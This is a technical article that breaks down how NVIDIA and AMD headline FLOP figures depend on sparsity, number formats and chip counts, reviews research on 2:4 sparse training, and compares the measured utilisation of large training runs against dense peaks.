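When NVIDIA introduced the A100, its datasheet for the DGX A100 server advertised "20X higher FLOPS for AI" than the previous generation. NVIDIA (2020) attributed this to TF32, a format for speeding up 32-bit work, and said that no code changes were required. According to slides from ALCF (2021), the supercomputing centre at Argonne National Laboratory, the older V100 reached 15.7 TFLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, while the A100 reaches 156 in dense TF32 and 312 in sparse TF32. The factor of 20 therefore depends on the sparse figure,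 and a program that ran unchanged, with ordinary weights, could gain a factor of 10 at most.

NVIDIA repeated the claim for the H100, promising one petaflop in TF32 "with zero code changes". TF32 runs at half the 16-bit rate on these chips, so the H100's dense TF32 peak is about 495 TFLOP/s. To reach a petaflop, the user has to supply weights with the 2:4 pattern.

AMD's datasheet for the MI300X advertises 13.7 times the peak AI performance of the MI250X, and states that the MI300X figure is for 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity and the MI250X figure is for 16-bit arithmetic. Slides by AMD (2024) list the MI250X at 383 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The MI300X's dense 16-bit peak is 3.4 times that. Using 8-bit values doubles the MI300X's peak, and sparsity doubles it again.

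The same method works for other headline figures, some of which don't include sparsity. NVIDIA said that the H100's tensor cores were up to six times as fast as the A100's, and mentioned the doubling from sparsity separately. In a table for the GB300 rack, NVIDIA claimed 70 times the 4-bit performance of an HGX H100 board. Both figures in that ratio are dense, but the rack's is for 72 chips using 4-bit arithmetic and the board's is for eight chips using 8-bit arithmetic. The factors in each row of the table below multiply to roughly the headline figure.

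| Headline | Faster hardware, same format | Cheaper format | More chips | Sparsity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 over V100, 20× | 1.24 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| H100 over A100, 6× | 3.2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MI300X over MI250X, 13.7× | 3.4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| GB300 rack over HGX H100, 70× | 2.5 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Rubin over Blackwell, 5× | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.43 |

The last row is NVIDIA's main claim for Rubin in inference. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reported 50 PFLOP/s, "5x that of Blackwell GB200". That ratio uses Blackwell's dense figure of 10 PFLOP/s. It falls to 3.5 if both figures are dense and 2.5 if both are sparse.

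NVIDIA did the reverse with the B300, advertising 1.5 times as much dense 4-bit compute as on the B200. The sparse figures show no gain, since both chips reach 20 petaflops. In each case the company chose the comparison with the larger gain, so a switch from dense to sparse figures between generations is a reason to recalculate the ratio.

The HGX page also includes a projection that Rubin will generate ten times as many tokens as the B200 in the same power budget. According to the small print, Rubin runs in sparse NVFP4 and the B200 in dense NVFP4. Going by the peak figures, sparsity accounts for a factor of only 1.43, so most of the projected gain would have to come from elsewhere, such as faster memory.

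### From chips to racks and data centres

Makers usually calculate a system's peak by multiplying the chip's peak by the number of chips, so if the chip figure assumes sparsity, the system figure does too. AMD advertises a platform with eight MI300Xs as 42 petaFLOPS of 8-bit performance with sparsity "for generative AI and ML training". The dense figure is 21 petaFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic and about 10.5 in 16-bit.

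The datasheet for NVIDIA's DGX B300, a server with eight B300 chips, lists "72 petaFLOPS of training performance" and 144 for inference among its key features, without mentioning format or sparsity in either line. The HGX page, which covers the same eight chips, shows that 72 is the sparse 8-bit peak and 144 is the sparse 4-bit peak. The dense equivalents are 36 and 108. The Rubin sheets use "training" only for dense figures, so the word refers to different measures in successive generations.

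The summed peaks of racks and data centres are large enough that announcements give them in exaFLOP/s (10^18 operations per second) or even zettaFLOP/s (10^21). The next table lists the peaks of several systems in exaFLOP/s.

| System | GPUs | Sparse 4-bit | Dense 4-bit | Dense 8-bit | Dense 16-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 72 | 1.44 | 1.08 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 72 | 3.6 | 2.52 | 1.26 | 0.29 |
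| AMD Helios rack (MI455X) | 72 | – | 2.9 | 1.4 | 0.36 |
| Rubin SuperPOD (eight racks) | 576 | 28.8 | 20.2 | 10.1 | 2.3 |
| Planned Japanese AI data centre | 27,500 | 1,375 | 963 | 481 | 110 |
| NVIDIA's 100 MW "AI factory" | 40,000 | 2,000 | 1,400 | 700 | 160 |

For the Japanese project, which NVIDIA calls national AI infrastructure, the company's rack page gives only the number of chips. This is more useful than a total because readers can calculate all four peaks from it. Those peaks differ by a factor of 12.5, mostly because of precision. For H100s, the largest advertised figure is four times the dense 16-bit one, and sparsity accounts for a factor of two. A supercomputer with 10,000 H100s could therefore be announced at 39.6 exaFLOP/s or at 9.9. The Tom's Hardware title *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives neither the format nor the kind of peak, so a reader has to find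 the number of GPUs to interpret the figure.

The 100-megawatt row may overstate even the sparse peak. Its count of 40,000 GPUs depends on MaxLPS, a power-management system that NVIDIA says can fit up to 40 percent more GPUs into the same power budget "at energy-efficient operating points". Chips running at such points may not reach their highest clock speed, but the row's total of 2 zettaFLOP/s is 40,000 times the full 50 PFLOP/s per chip.

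Comparisons between makers also mix dense and sparse figures. Tom's Hardware's *AMD touts Instinct MI430X, MI440X, and MI455X AI accelerators* gives the Helios rack 2.9 exaFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, which is less than the Rubin rack's sparse 3.6 but more than its dense 2.52. For single chips, Digital Citizen's *AMD Instinct MI455X Brings 432GB of HBM4* compares AMD's 40 PFLOP/s with Rubin's sparse 50 and puts NVIDIA ahead. AMD claims a 15 percent lead for the same chip, which fits only a comparison with Rubin's dense 35. AMD's comparison is like for like, although a customer who can use Rubin's sparsity would have reason to prefer Digital Citizen's.

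### The case for printing the figure, and the objections

NVIDIA argues that Rubin customers can get the sparse rate without extra work. At Hot Chips, the company said most models need no changes or retraining, and its benchmark results with sparsity were close to the dense ones. It also showed two nearly identical images, one from a dense 16-bit model and one from sparse NVFP4, which ServeTheHome called "just one handpicked data point". If NVIDIA's accuracy results hold up in customers' own models, the 50 PFLOP/s figure will be a better guide to ordinary use than earlier sparse peaks were, since those required pruning the model first.

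For the earlier chips, minseoc03's objection is hard to get around: Blackwell's 2:4 sparsity was something "almost nobody used in practice".

chuanli11 (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72*, raises a different problem. NVIDIA claims speedups of 3.5× in training and 5× in inference for Rubin, but had published no breakdown of them when the post appeared in January. The post's own estimate is that most workloads will run 1.5 to 2 times as fast as on the GB300 rack without special tuning. That is a hypothesis, not a measurement. It is below even the dense 4-bit ratio between the two racks, 2.3, which is plausible given how far real work usually falls short of peak.

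Competitors undo the doubling when they cite a rival's figures. In the footnotes to *Supercharging AI and HPC*, AMD notes that NVIDIA published its H200 figures "using sparsity" and lists the chip at half of them, 989.4 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. But AMD also uses sparse figures to advertise its own chips. Its product brief for the MI300X includes 5.2 PFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic "with sparsity" among the headline figures, though the label is next to the number, where a reader is likely to see it.

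Labels can also disappear or change when others copy the figures. CodeSOTA's *MI300X* (2026), a page that compares hardware and rental prices, lists the chip's dense 16-bit throughput as 2,615 TFLOP/s, but AMD's datasheet gives that number as the sparse figure. A price per operation calculated from that page would be half the correct dense value.

### Recovering the dense peak from a spec sheet

1. Find the row for the number format the workload uses. "AI performance" with no format is usually the lowest precision the chip supports.
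2. Read the footnote for that row. If it says "dense", use the figure as it is.
3. If the sheet prints two figures, take the dense one and ignore their order, which differs between sheets. Don't calculate it from the sparse one.
4. If only a sparse figure appears, halve it when the footnote says to. Without such a footnote, look for the maker's technical documentation, especially for 4-bit formats.
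5. Divide by the number of GPUs. A "superchip" may contain two, and NVIDIA for a time planned to count the two pieces of silicon in each Rubin GPU separately, which turned a 72-GPU rack into an "NVL144".
6. Compare the result with an independent list or a competitor's footnotes.

Converting the GB300 rack's figures takes most of these steps. NVIDIA lists the rack at 360 PFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, 720 in 8-bit, and both 1,440 and 1,080 in 4-bit. OpenZeka's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a copy of an earlier version of the table, has a footnote saying that all tensor core figures are "with sparsity unless otherwise noted". Without sparsity, the 16-bit figure therefore halves to 180, or 2.5 PFLOP/s for each of the 72 GPUs, and the 8-bit figure halves to 360, or 5 per GPU. The 4-bit figure without sparsity is the printed 1,080, or 15 per GPU. Halving the 1,440 would have given 10 per GPU.

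## Why 2:4 sparsity is hard to use in training

NVIDIA's "training performance" figure for the DGX B300 assumes 2:4 sparsity. To benefit from this sparsity, a developer has to maintain the pattern while the weights change at every step. The backward pass also uses the weights with rows and columns swapped, and a third of the training arithmetic doesn't use the weights. Researchers have worked on these problems since at least 2021, but *S-STE* (Hu, Zhu and Chen, 2024) still described this kind of sparsity as "not yet used to accelerate pre-training", the long first phase in which a model learns from general data.

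### Three multiplications per layer

*Accelerating Transformer Pre-training with 2:4 Sparsity* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the three matrix multiplications behind the rule of six operations per parameter, for a layer with input X, weights W and output Z:

| Multiplication | Formula | Adds up over | What the hardware needs from W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward pass | Z = XWᵀ | Inputs | Two zeros in every four weights along each row |
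| Input gradient | ∇X = ∇Z W | Outputs | Two zeros in every four weights along each column |
| Weight gradient | ∇W = ∇Zᵀ X | Tokens | W does not appear |

Here ∇ stands for a gradient, which measures how the model's error changes with each entry of a matrix, and ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. W has one row per output and one column per input.

A tensor core can skip zeros only along the dimension that a multiplication sums over. An ordinary 2:4 mask puts two zeros in every four weights along each row, which is enough for the forward pass, but it doesn't guarantee the same pattern along the columns. For example, if four neighbouring rows all keep only the first two of their first four weights, the first two columns of that block contain no zeros. The input gradient sums along the columns, so it has to run as a dense multiplication.

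Zeros in W don't create zeros in X or ∇Z, so they don't speed up the computation of the weight gradient. If the mask never changes, training needs only half of the entries in ∇W, but the hardware can't skip the other half because each entry is a whole dot product and the hardware only skips terms within one.

### The speedup ceiling

Suppose each multiplication takes one unit of time when dense and half a unit when sparse. If only the forward pass is sparse, the speedup is:

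3 / (½ + 1 + 1) = 1.2

If the input gradient is sparse too, it is:

3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5

Sparse weights alone therefore can't speed up a layer's training by more than 1.5×, even on a chip that reaches its sparse peak. A larger speedup requires zeros in the data or the gradients used to compute the weight gradient.

A training step also includes work outside these layers, such as attention scores, communication and weight updates. If the layers take 80 percent of the step and sparsity cuts their time to two thirds, the step's speedup is 1 / (0.2 + 0.8 × ⅔), or about 1.36×. If sparse multiplications run 1.6 times as fast as dense ones, which is near the better measurements on data-centre chips, the speedup is 1.25×.

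| Sparse multiplications | Layers alone, 2× kernels | Whole step, 2× kernels | Whole step, 1.6× kernels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward pass | 1.20 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| Forward pass and input gradient | 1.50 | 1.36 | 1.25 |
| All three | 2.00 | 1.67 | 1.43 |

None of these figures includes the time to choose a mask and compress the weights.

### Training while the mask changes

A developer who prunes a finished model can see which weights are large. At the start of training the weights are random, so the method has to find a good mask and good weights together. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Learning N:M Fine-grained Structured Sparse Neural Networks From Scratch*, do this by keeping a dense copy of the weights. Each step has three parts:

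1. Prune the dense copy by keeping the two largest of every four weights.
2. Run the forward and backward passes with the pruned weights.
3. Apply the resulting gradient to the whole dense copy, including the weights that pruning set to zero.

Researchers call this a straight-through estimator (STE) because the gradient passes through the pruning step as if it weren't there. A pruned weight can therefore grow and return to the network later.

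During training, weights can alternate indefinitely between being kept and being pruned. *S-STE*, by Hu and colleagues, gives an example with two weights, 0.2 and 0.1, and an error equal to the square of their difference. Ordinary training with a step size of 0.25 moves both weights to 0.15 and reduces the error to zero. If pruning keeps only the larger weight, the network uses 0.2 and 0, and the resulting gradient changes the unpruned weights to 0.1 and 0.2. The second weight is now larger, so the next step moves the pair back to 0.2 and 0.1, and the cycle repeats without reducing the error.

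With plain straight-through training, the share of mask entries that change at each step can stay at about 6 percent throughout a transformer's training. In a healthy run, this share rises early and then falls towards zero.

Zhou and colleagues' remedy, SR-STE, shrinks the pruned weights slightly at every step so that they are less likely to return. On ResNet-18, an image classifier, this raised accuracy from 69.9 to 71.2 percent. The larger ResNet-50 reached 77.0 percent, against 77.3 for the dense version. A translation model with 63 million weights scored 27.23 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, against 27.31 for its dense version. These losses are small, but the method was meant to speed up the finished model rather than its training. Only the forward pass is sparse, so training can be at most 1.2× as fast, and Zhou and colleagues published no training times.

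SR-STE also requires developers to tune the strength of the shrinking. Hu and colleagues found that the best value varied from 0.000001 to 0.002 across transformers. Searching that range with full training runs would take far more time than sparsity saves. They instead try several values briefly at the start of training and choose one whose masks change somewhat less often than a dense model's.

### Masks that work in both directions

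*Accelerated Sparse Neural Training* (Hubara, Chmiel and colleagues, 2021) proposed transposable masks, which keep the 2:4 pattern when transposed. For example, a 4 × 4 block can have the rows 1100, 1010, 0101 and 0011, where 1 marks a weight to keep. Every row and every column has exactly two ones, so the forward pass and the input gradient can both use the sparse instructions. That raises the maximum speedup from 1.2× to 1.5×.

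The second requirement leaves far fewer masks to choose from. Each row of four has six possible 2:4 patterns, so a 4 × 4 block has 6⁴ = 1,296 ordinary masks. Only 90 of these are transposable, according to an exhaustive search by Hu and colleagues; an earlier formula from Hubara and colleagues gives 144. With fewer choices, a mask is more likely to remove a large weight. In tests on ResNet-18, accuracy rose with the number of possible masks.

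Hubara and colleagues therefore used a looser pattern, 4:8, in their main experiments. ResNet-50 reached 77.1 percent accuracy, compared with 77.3 percent for the dense version. The language model BERT-base scored 88.38 after fine-tuning on a question-answering test, compared with 88.52 for the dense version. But NVIDIA's sparse tensor cores accelerate only 2:4, so they could not have run these masks at double speed. The paper's 2× speedup for the multiplications was projected rather than measured.

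Finding the best transposable mask is hard because keeping a weight affects both its row and its column. An exact method added 70 percent to ResNet-50's training time, even though it ran only once every 40 steps. A faster method, which removes the smallest weights first, added 14 percent. Hubara and colleagues had not optimised the code, but a 14 percent overhead would reduce a 1.5× speedup to 1.24×.

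*Bi-directional Masks for Efficient N:M Sparse Training* (2023) argues that the restriction reduces accuracy too much and proposes separate masks for the forward and backward passes. In *SLoPe*, Mozaffari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) timed the published code on five image classifiers and found that training ran 3 to 8.4 times slower than dense training.

The more recent *TSENOR* (Meng, Makni and Mazumder, 2025) instead widens the choice of masks, using a solver that finds transposable masks for blocks of any size in models with billions of weights. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model pruned to a transposable 16:32 pattern did better than the same model with ordinary 2:4 sparsity, which supports the idea that larger blocks make up for requiring masks to be transposable. However, this result comes from pruning a finished model, and sparse tensor cores don't accept the 16:32 pattern either.

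### The first whole-network timings

Hu and colleagues say their 2024 method, fully sparse training, was the first to speed up transformer pre-training end to end with 2:4 sparsity. It makes all three multiplications sparse in the transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

Transposable masks cover the first two. For the weight gradient, the method prunes ∇Z, the gradient arriving from the next layer. Always dropping the smallest values would bias the result, so it prunes at random in a way that is correct on average. In a simpler version that keeps one of every two values, a pair of 3 and 1 would become 4 and 0 three times out of four, and 0 and 4 otherwise, so the averages would still be 3 and 1.

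The method reduces the time spent on masks by testing all 90 candidates for each block in one fast operation, once every 40 steps. In a profile of one transformer block, finding and applying masks took less than 3 percent of the time that sparsity saved, so mask search is not a strong objection to the method, at least on this hardware.

The speedup still shrank from the layer to the block to the whole model. The feed-forward layers ran 1.65 times as fast, but they took only 63 percent of the block's time, so the block ran 1.32 times as fast. Whole models from GPT-2, an early family of language models, trained 1.18 to 1.21 times as fast. These timings come from an RTX 3090, a gaming card, and gaming cards may come closer to the full 2× than data-centre chips do. Mozaffari and colleagues timed the same method on models with 2.6 to 66 billion parameters and found them only 1.06 to 1.11 times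 as fast.

The last sixth of the training steps are dense, to recover accuracy. If the 1.21× speedup applies only to the sparse steps, the whole run would be about 1.17 times as fast as a fully dense one.

Hu and colleagues call the resulting GPT-2 models lossless, based on their scores on language tests. The models do less well on validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

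| Parameters | Dense loss | Sparse loss | Gap | Dense GLUE score | Sparse GLUE score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 124 million | 2.907 | 2.952 | 0.045 | 73.9 | 74.3 |
| 350 million | 2.618 | 2.688 | 0.070 | 76.3 | 77.1 |
| 774 million | 2.493 | 2.564 | 0.071 | 76.2 | 77.1 |
| 1.56 billion | 2.399 | 2.489 | 0.090 | 76.5 | 77.1 |

The dense models' scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, barely change between 350 million and 1.56 billion parameters, so the test is too coarse to rule out a loss of quality. By validation loss, the largest sparse model is about as good as the dense model half its size. If both were trained on the same amount of text, the smaller dense model would need about half the computation, a much larger reduction than a 1.2× speedup provides.

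In a similar comparison, two earlier sparse methods did no better than a smaller dense model. The researchers trained a dense BERT model with feed-forward layers half as wide, which needs as many operations as a 2:4 version. It averaged 77.9 on GLUE, while the two earlier methods each averaged 77.7. Fully sparse training averaged 79.6, and the full dense model averaged 79.8.

### Smoother pruning

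*S-STE* traces much of the instability to the sudden jump when two weights swap order by magnitude. Ordinary pruning turns the weights 5, 3.01, 3 and 1 into 5, 3.01, 0 and 0. If the second weight falls to 2.99, the result is 5, 0, 3 and 0. A change of 0.02 in one weight therefore switches one connection off and another on, and the gradient does not account for this jump.

S-STE instead moves all four weights toward zero by the third-largest absolute value, and sets any that would cross zero to zero. The same weights become 2, 0.01, 0 and 0 before the change and 2.01, 0, 0.01 and 0 after it, so connections appear and disappear gradually. Because the subtraction shrinks the surviving weights, S-STE multiplies them by a scale factor that it calculates once at the start. Masks changed about as often as in dense training, and there was no shrinking strength to tune.

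A short test on a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters shows how much each additional sparse multiplication raises the loss. The dense model's loss after 4,000 steps was 3.395.

| Sparse multiplications in S-STE | Ceiling for the layers | Loss | Gap to dense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward pass | 1.2× | 3.433 | 0.039 |
| Forward pass and weight gradient | 1.5× | 3.448 | 0.053 |
| Forward pass and input gradient | 1.5× | 3.464 | 0.070 |
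| All three | 2× | 3.477 | 0.083 |

Hu and colleagues chose the second row, which has the same ceiling as the third but loses less quality. This choice leaves the input gradient dense, so the method doesn't need transposable masks.

In the full run at this size, S-STE reached a loss of 2.547, against 2.493 for dense training and 2.564 for fully sparse training. It has no dense phase at the end, so the finished model is still sparse and can run faster too. At 124 and 350 million parameters, however, S-STE had a higher loss than fully sparse training.

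The quality runs used 8-bit arithmetic, but the speed tests did not. On an H100, sparse 8-bit multiplication with NVIDIA's library was only 1.27 times as fast as dense, so the researchers went back to the RTX 3090 and 16-bit arithmetic. Whole GPT-2 networks trained 1.17 to 1.18 times as fast. (Shao and colleagues' more recent tests found 1.73× for an H100 multiplication of the same size, so the library may have improved.)

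### Choosing the mask once

SLoPe chooses a mask at random before training and never changes it. One reason Mozaffari and colleagues give is that preparing a sparse matrix with NVIDIA's library took longer than multiplying it, so changing the mask often can cancel the speedup from sparsity. The other is that a changing mask spends training effort on weights that the final model won't contain.

A fixed mask still has to work for both the forward and backward passes. SLoPe prunes the weights along the rows for the forward pass, then prunes the result along the columns for the input gradient. The second pruning removes about 9.4 percent of all entries on average, which leaves 40.6 percent nonzero instead of 50. The backward pass therefore uses slightly different weights from the forward pass, but the paper includes a proof that, for random masks, the errors average out after rescaling.

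SLoPe adds a low-rank adapter to each layer in the last 1 percent of training. The adapter is the product of two thin matrices and gives the layer some extra capacity for little extra arithmetic.

SLoPe reports the largest set of whole-model training times. It prunes weights in both the attention and feed-forward layers. The measured speedups were 1.13× for a model with 2.6 billion parameters, 1.16× for Llama 3 8B and 1.20× for a model with 66 billion parameters. The highest speedup was 1.25×, the same as the estimate above for 1.6× kernels. Training with SLoPe also needed about a third less memory than dense training, while fully sparse training needed 15 to 27 percent more than dense training.

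A fixed mask solves the overhead problem but noticeably lowers quality. Mozaffari and colleagues tested quality only up to 774 million parameters, and the sparse GPT-2 models consistently predicted text less well than the dense ones. The GLUE score of BERT-Large (355 million parameters) fell from 80.2 to 77.4, and the largest adapter raised it only to 78.2. The speed tests lasted 1,000 iterations, far too few to train a model.

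The same researchers tried pruning ∇Z, as fully sparse training does, and training diverged within a few iterations. They pruned it either with fixed random masks or by keeping the largest values. Neither method preserves the average, which may be why pruning ∇Z worked for Hu and colleagues but not for them.

### Zeros in the data instead of the weights

In *Accelerating Transformer Inference and Training with 2:4 Activation Sparsity* (2025), Haziza, Chou and colleagues at Meta leave the weights dense and use zeros that arise in the activations. A standard feed-forward block multiplies its input by one weight matrix, applies a simple function to every value and multiplies the result by a second weight matrix. The researchers use squared ReLU for this function, which sets negative values to zero and squares the rest. As training progresses, 84 to 98 percent of the values become zero, depending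 on the layer. Most groups of four therefore already fit the 2:4 pattern, and enforcing it in the forward pass drops only about 1 percent of the nonzero values.

The gradient flowing back through the function has zeros in the same places, so four of the block's six multiplications can be sparse.

| Multiplication | First weight matrix | Second weight matrix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forward pass | Dense | Sparse activations |
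| Input gradient | Sparse gradients | Dense |
| Weight gradient | Sparse gradients | Sparse activations |

The ceiling for the block is again 1.5×, but this method speeds up the weight gradients, which sparse weights can't do.

Weight gradients are summed over tokens, so using 2:4 sparsity to compute them requires each feature (one column of the activations) to have at least two zeros in every four consecutive tokens. Some features are zero only 20 percent of the time, and others are active for ten tokens in a row. The method therefore computes the least sparse 5 percent of features densely and shuffles the tokens before they enter the block. It also trains densely for the first 1,000 steps, until enough zeros have appeared.

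The results depend heavily on these details. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the full method on 63 billion tokens reached a loss of 2.652, compared with 2.651 for the dense version. (The paper labels these figures as perplexity, but they are the right size for losses.) Without the shuffling, the loss levelled off early and ended at 2.919. When the backward pass could use values that the forward pass had dropped, training diverged after about 42,000 steps.

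This result is the best match to a dense model that any of these studies achieved without a long phase of dense training. However, Haziza and colleagues only emulated the sparsity in the quality test, by putting the zeros in place and multiplying densely, so the run was no faster. In separate tests, the block's forward pass ran up to 1.3 times as fast, but they were still writing the software needed to time a whole training step.

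The method also depends on squared ReLU, but many language models use SwiGLU, which almost never produces exact zeros. The researchers reply that squared ReLU did as well as SwiGLU in their tests, with a dense loss of 2.651 against 2.654, and that developers have trained larger models with it.

### Making all six multiplications sparse

Two of the same researchers, with other colleagues at Meta, extended this work in *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues, 2026). They used 2:4 weights in the two cases marked dense in the table above, with S-STE's smoother pruning. Each weight matrix needs the pattern in only one direction, so it doesn't need a transposable mask.

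The other four multiplications used the VENOM format, which can exploit more zeros than 2:4. It divides the matrix into tiles, keeps four columns in each and applies the 2:4 pattern to them. If a tile has 16 columns, 87.5 percent of its values are zero. To make the zeros fit the tiles, the method groups similar features, sends each token to the groups that suit it best and places tokens with the same groups next to one another. In isolated tests, these multiplications ran about six times as fast as dense ones.

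They tested sparse weights and sparse activations on a model with about a billion parameters, so the damage from each can be compared. Every step in these runs was sparse, and the loss with dense training was 2.758.

| What is sparse | Training loss | Change from dense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First weight matrix, forward pass | 2.784 | +0.026 |
| First weight matrix, both directions | 2.798 | +0.040 |
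| Both weight matrices, forward pass | 2.844 | +0.086 |
| Activations, 2:4 | 2.755 | −0.003 |
| Activations, VENOM | 2.789 | +0.031 |

The result for 2:4 activations supports the earlier finding that they do almost no harm. Pruning both weight matrices did more damage than the combined damage from pruning each alone.

Keeping both weights and activations sparse for all 60,000 training steps lowered the average score on six language tests from 0.527 to 0.508. (The paper prints the lower average as 0.467, which doesn't match its six scores.) The remedy is to finish training with dense steps. At one billion parameters, 30,000 sparse steps followed by 30,000 dense ones matched the dense model's average score and loss. At seven billion, 10,000 sparse steps followed by 38,000 dense ones gave a loss of 1.866, compared with 1.863 for the dense model.

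Madhyastha and colleagues calculated the speedups from isolated multiplications and did not time whole training steps. They estimate that a sparse step runs 2.2 times as fast as a dense one. For the smaller model, where half the steps are sparse, this gives an overall speedup of about 1.37×. They list 1.387× for the larger model, but in their schedule 38,000 of its 48,000 steps are dense, so the speedup could not exceed 1.26× even if the sparse steps took no time. At 2.2× per sparse step, it would be about 1.13×.

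### Distance from frontier scale

The table gives the largest quality test for each method, with its speedup where one exists. The quality and speed figures often come from different models or hardware.

| Method | Largest quality test | Training data | Result, sparse against dense | Whole-step training speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SR-STE, Zhou and colleagues | Translation model, 63 million parameters | WMT'14 | BLEU 27.23 against 27.31 | Not measured |
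| Transposable 4:8 masks, Hubara and colleagues | BERT-Large, retrained after pruning | SQuAD | F1 91.67 against 91.1 | Not measured |
| Fully sparse training, Hu and colleagues | GPT-2, 1.56 billion | OpenWebText | Loss 2.489 against 2.399 | 1.18–1.21×, or 1.06–1.11× when re-timed |
| S-STE, Hu and colleagues | GPT-2, 774 million | OpenWebText | Loss 2.547 against 2.493 | 1.17–1.18× |
| SLoPe, Mozaffari and colleagues | GPT-2, 774 million | OpenWebText | Worse text prediction | 1.13–1.25× |
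| 2:4 activations, Haziza and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 63 billion tokens of DCLM | Loss 2.652 against 2.651 | Not measured |
| Sparse weights and activations, Madhyastha and colleagues | 7 billion | 48,000 steps on DCLM | Loss 1.866 against 1.863 | Not measured, about 1.13× by calculation |

Madhyastha and colleagues put the largest training runs at more than 10^25 FLOP. At six operations per parameter per token, the 1.5-billion-parameter run took about 5.7 × 10^20 FLOP, nearly 18,000 times less. If the 7-billion-parameter run processed about two million tokens per step, as in an earlier Meta run at that size, it trained on about 100 billion tokens and took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, more than 2,000 times less than a frontier run.

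Some results suggest that sparse training becomes harder as models grow. The loss gap in fully sparse training doubled between 124 million and 1.56 billion parameters, and the share of dense steps in the 2026 method rose from half to almost four fifths between one and seven billion. With S-STE, however, the gap was smaller at 774 million parameters than at 350 million. Too few sizes have been tested for a developer to predict the loss of quality at frontier scale, and even a small loss could outweigh a 10 or 20 percent gain in speed.

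## What frontier training runs achieve, and the error from using the sparse peak

A few developers publish enough about their largest training runs to show the throughput their chips achieved. They measure it against the dense peak and attribute their gains to parallelism, communication and number formats rather than to 2:4 sparsity.

Meta trained the language model Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 400 TFLOP/s per GPU and an MFU of 41 percent at that scale, in the 16-bit format BF16. It reports 430 TFLOP/s and 43 percent with 8,192 GPUs, and 380 TFLOP/s and 38 percent in a stage with very long texts. Dividing throughput by MFU gives the peak that Meta used. The three results lie between 976 and 1,000 TFLOP/s, which is consistent with the dense peak of 989 TFLOP/s, given rounding. The 400 TFLOP/s figure is only 20 percent of the sparse peak of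 1,979 TFLOP/s.

The same division works for DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on 2,048 H800s, a variant of the H100. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports 385 TFLOP/s and 38.9 percent utilisation if the operation count for attention includes only the token pairs the model uses, and 432 TFLOP/s and 43.7 percent if it includes every pair. Either way, the division gives a peak of about 989 TFLOP/s.

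V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. The training run processed 272.8 billion tokens per day, so at six operations per active parameter per token, each GPU sustained about 342 TFLOP/s. DeepSeek's figures are higher because they also include attention operations.

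DeepSeek's timings also show some of the reasons throughput fell below the peak. GPUs sat idle for about 2 seconds of a 19.9-second training step, waiting for work from other GPUs. Up to 20 of each chip's multiprocessors handled communication instead of the model's arithmetic.

Reflection, another developer of open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), trained Beam on 6,144 B300s. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calculates MFU against the dense BF16 peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s. MFU was 21 percent once a run had settled, but averaged 18 percent because speed recovered slowly after each restart.

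The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, tested its training software on the same chip. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) reports 858 TFLOP/s per GPU with a 1.2-trillion-parameter model, using MXFP8, an 8-bit format.

| Run | GPUs | Format | TFLOP/s per GPU | Share of dense 16-bit peak | Share of sparse 16-bit peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
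| Llama 3 405B | 8,192 H100 | BF16 | 430 | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 H100 | BF16 | 400 | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3 405B, long texts | 16,384 H100 | BF16 | 380 | 38% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800 | Mixed, with FP8 | 385–432 | 39–44% | 19–22% |
| Beam, average | 6,144 B300 | Mixed | 405 | 18% | 9% |
| Olmo-core speed test | 512 B300 | Mixed, with MXFP8 | 858 | 38% | 19% |

Beam's GPUs did about as much useful arithmetic as Llama 3's, although their dense peak is 2.3 times as high. This is probably partly because Beam uses only 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token. Tao and colleagues explain that storing weights and synchronising updates take time in proportion to all the parameters, while useful arithmetic grows only with the active ones. However, in their own test on 512 GPUs, a mixture-of-experts model ran faster than Beam did.

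Smaller runs can get closer to the peak. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data, reports 558 TFLOP/s on each of 128 H100s, or 56 percent of the dense peak. It compares this with 794.5 TFLOP/s, which an outside guide gives as the highest achievable matrix multiplication speed on an H100. That maximum is about 80 percent of the dense peak, so an MFU above that for a whole training run on H100s would suggest a counting error or skipped operations.

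### Evidence that these runs were dense

MFU alone cannot show whether a run used sparsity. Its numerator is normally all the arithmetic that a model of that shape requires, including operations on zeros, so a sparse run looks like a faster dense one. If sparsity made a dense run with 33 percent MFU 1.2 times as fast, its MFU would rise to 40 percent, which is an ordinary result.

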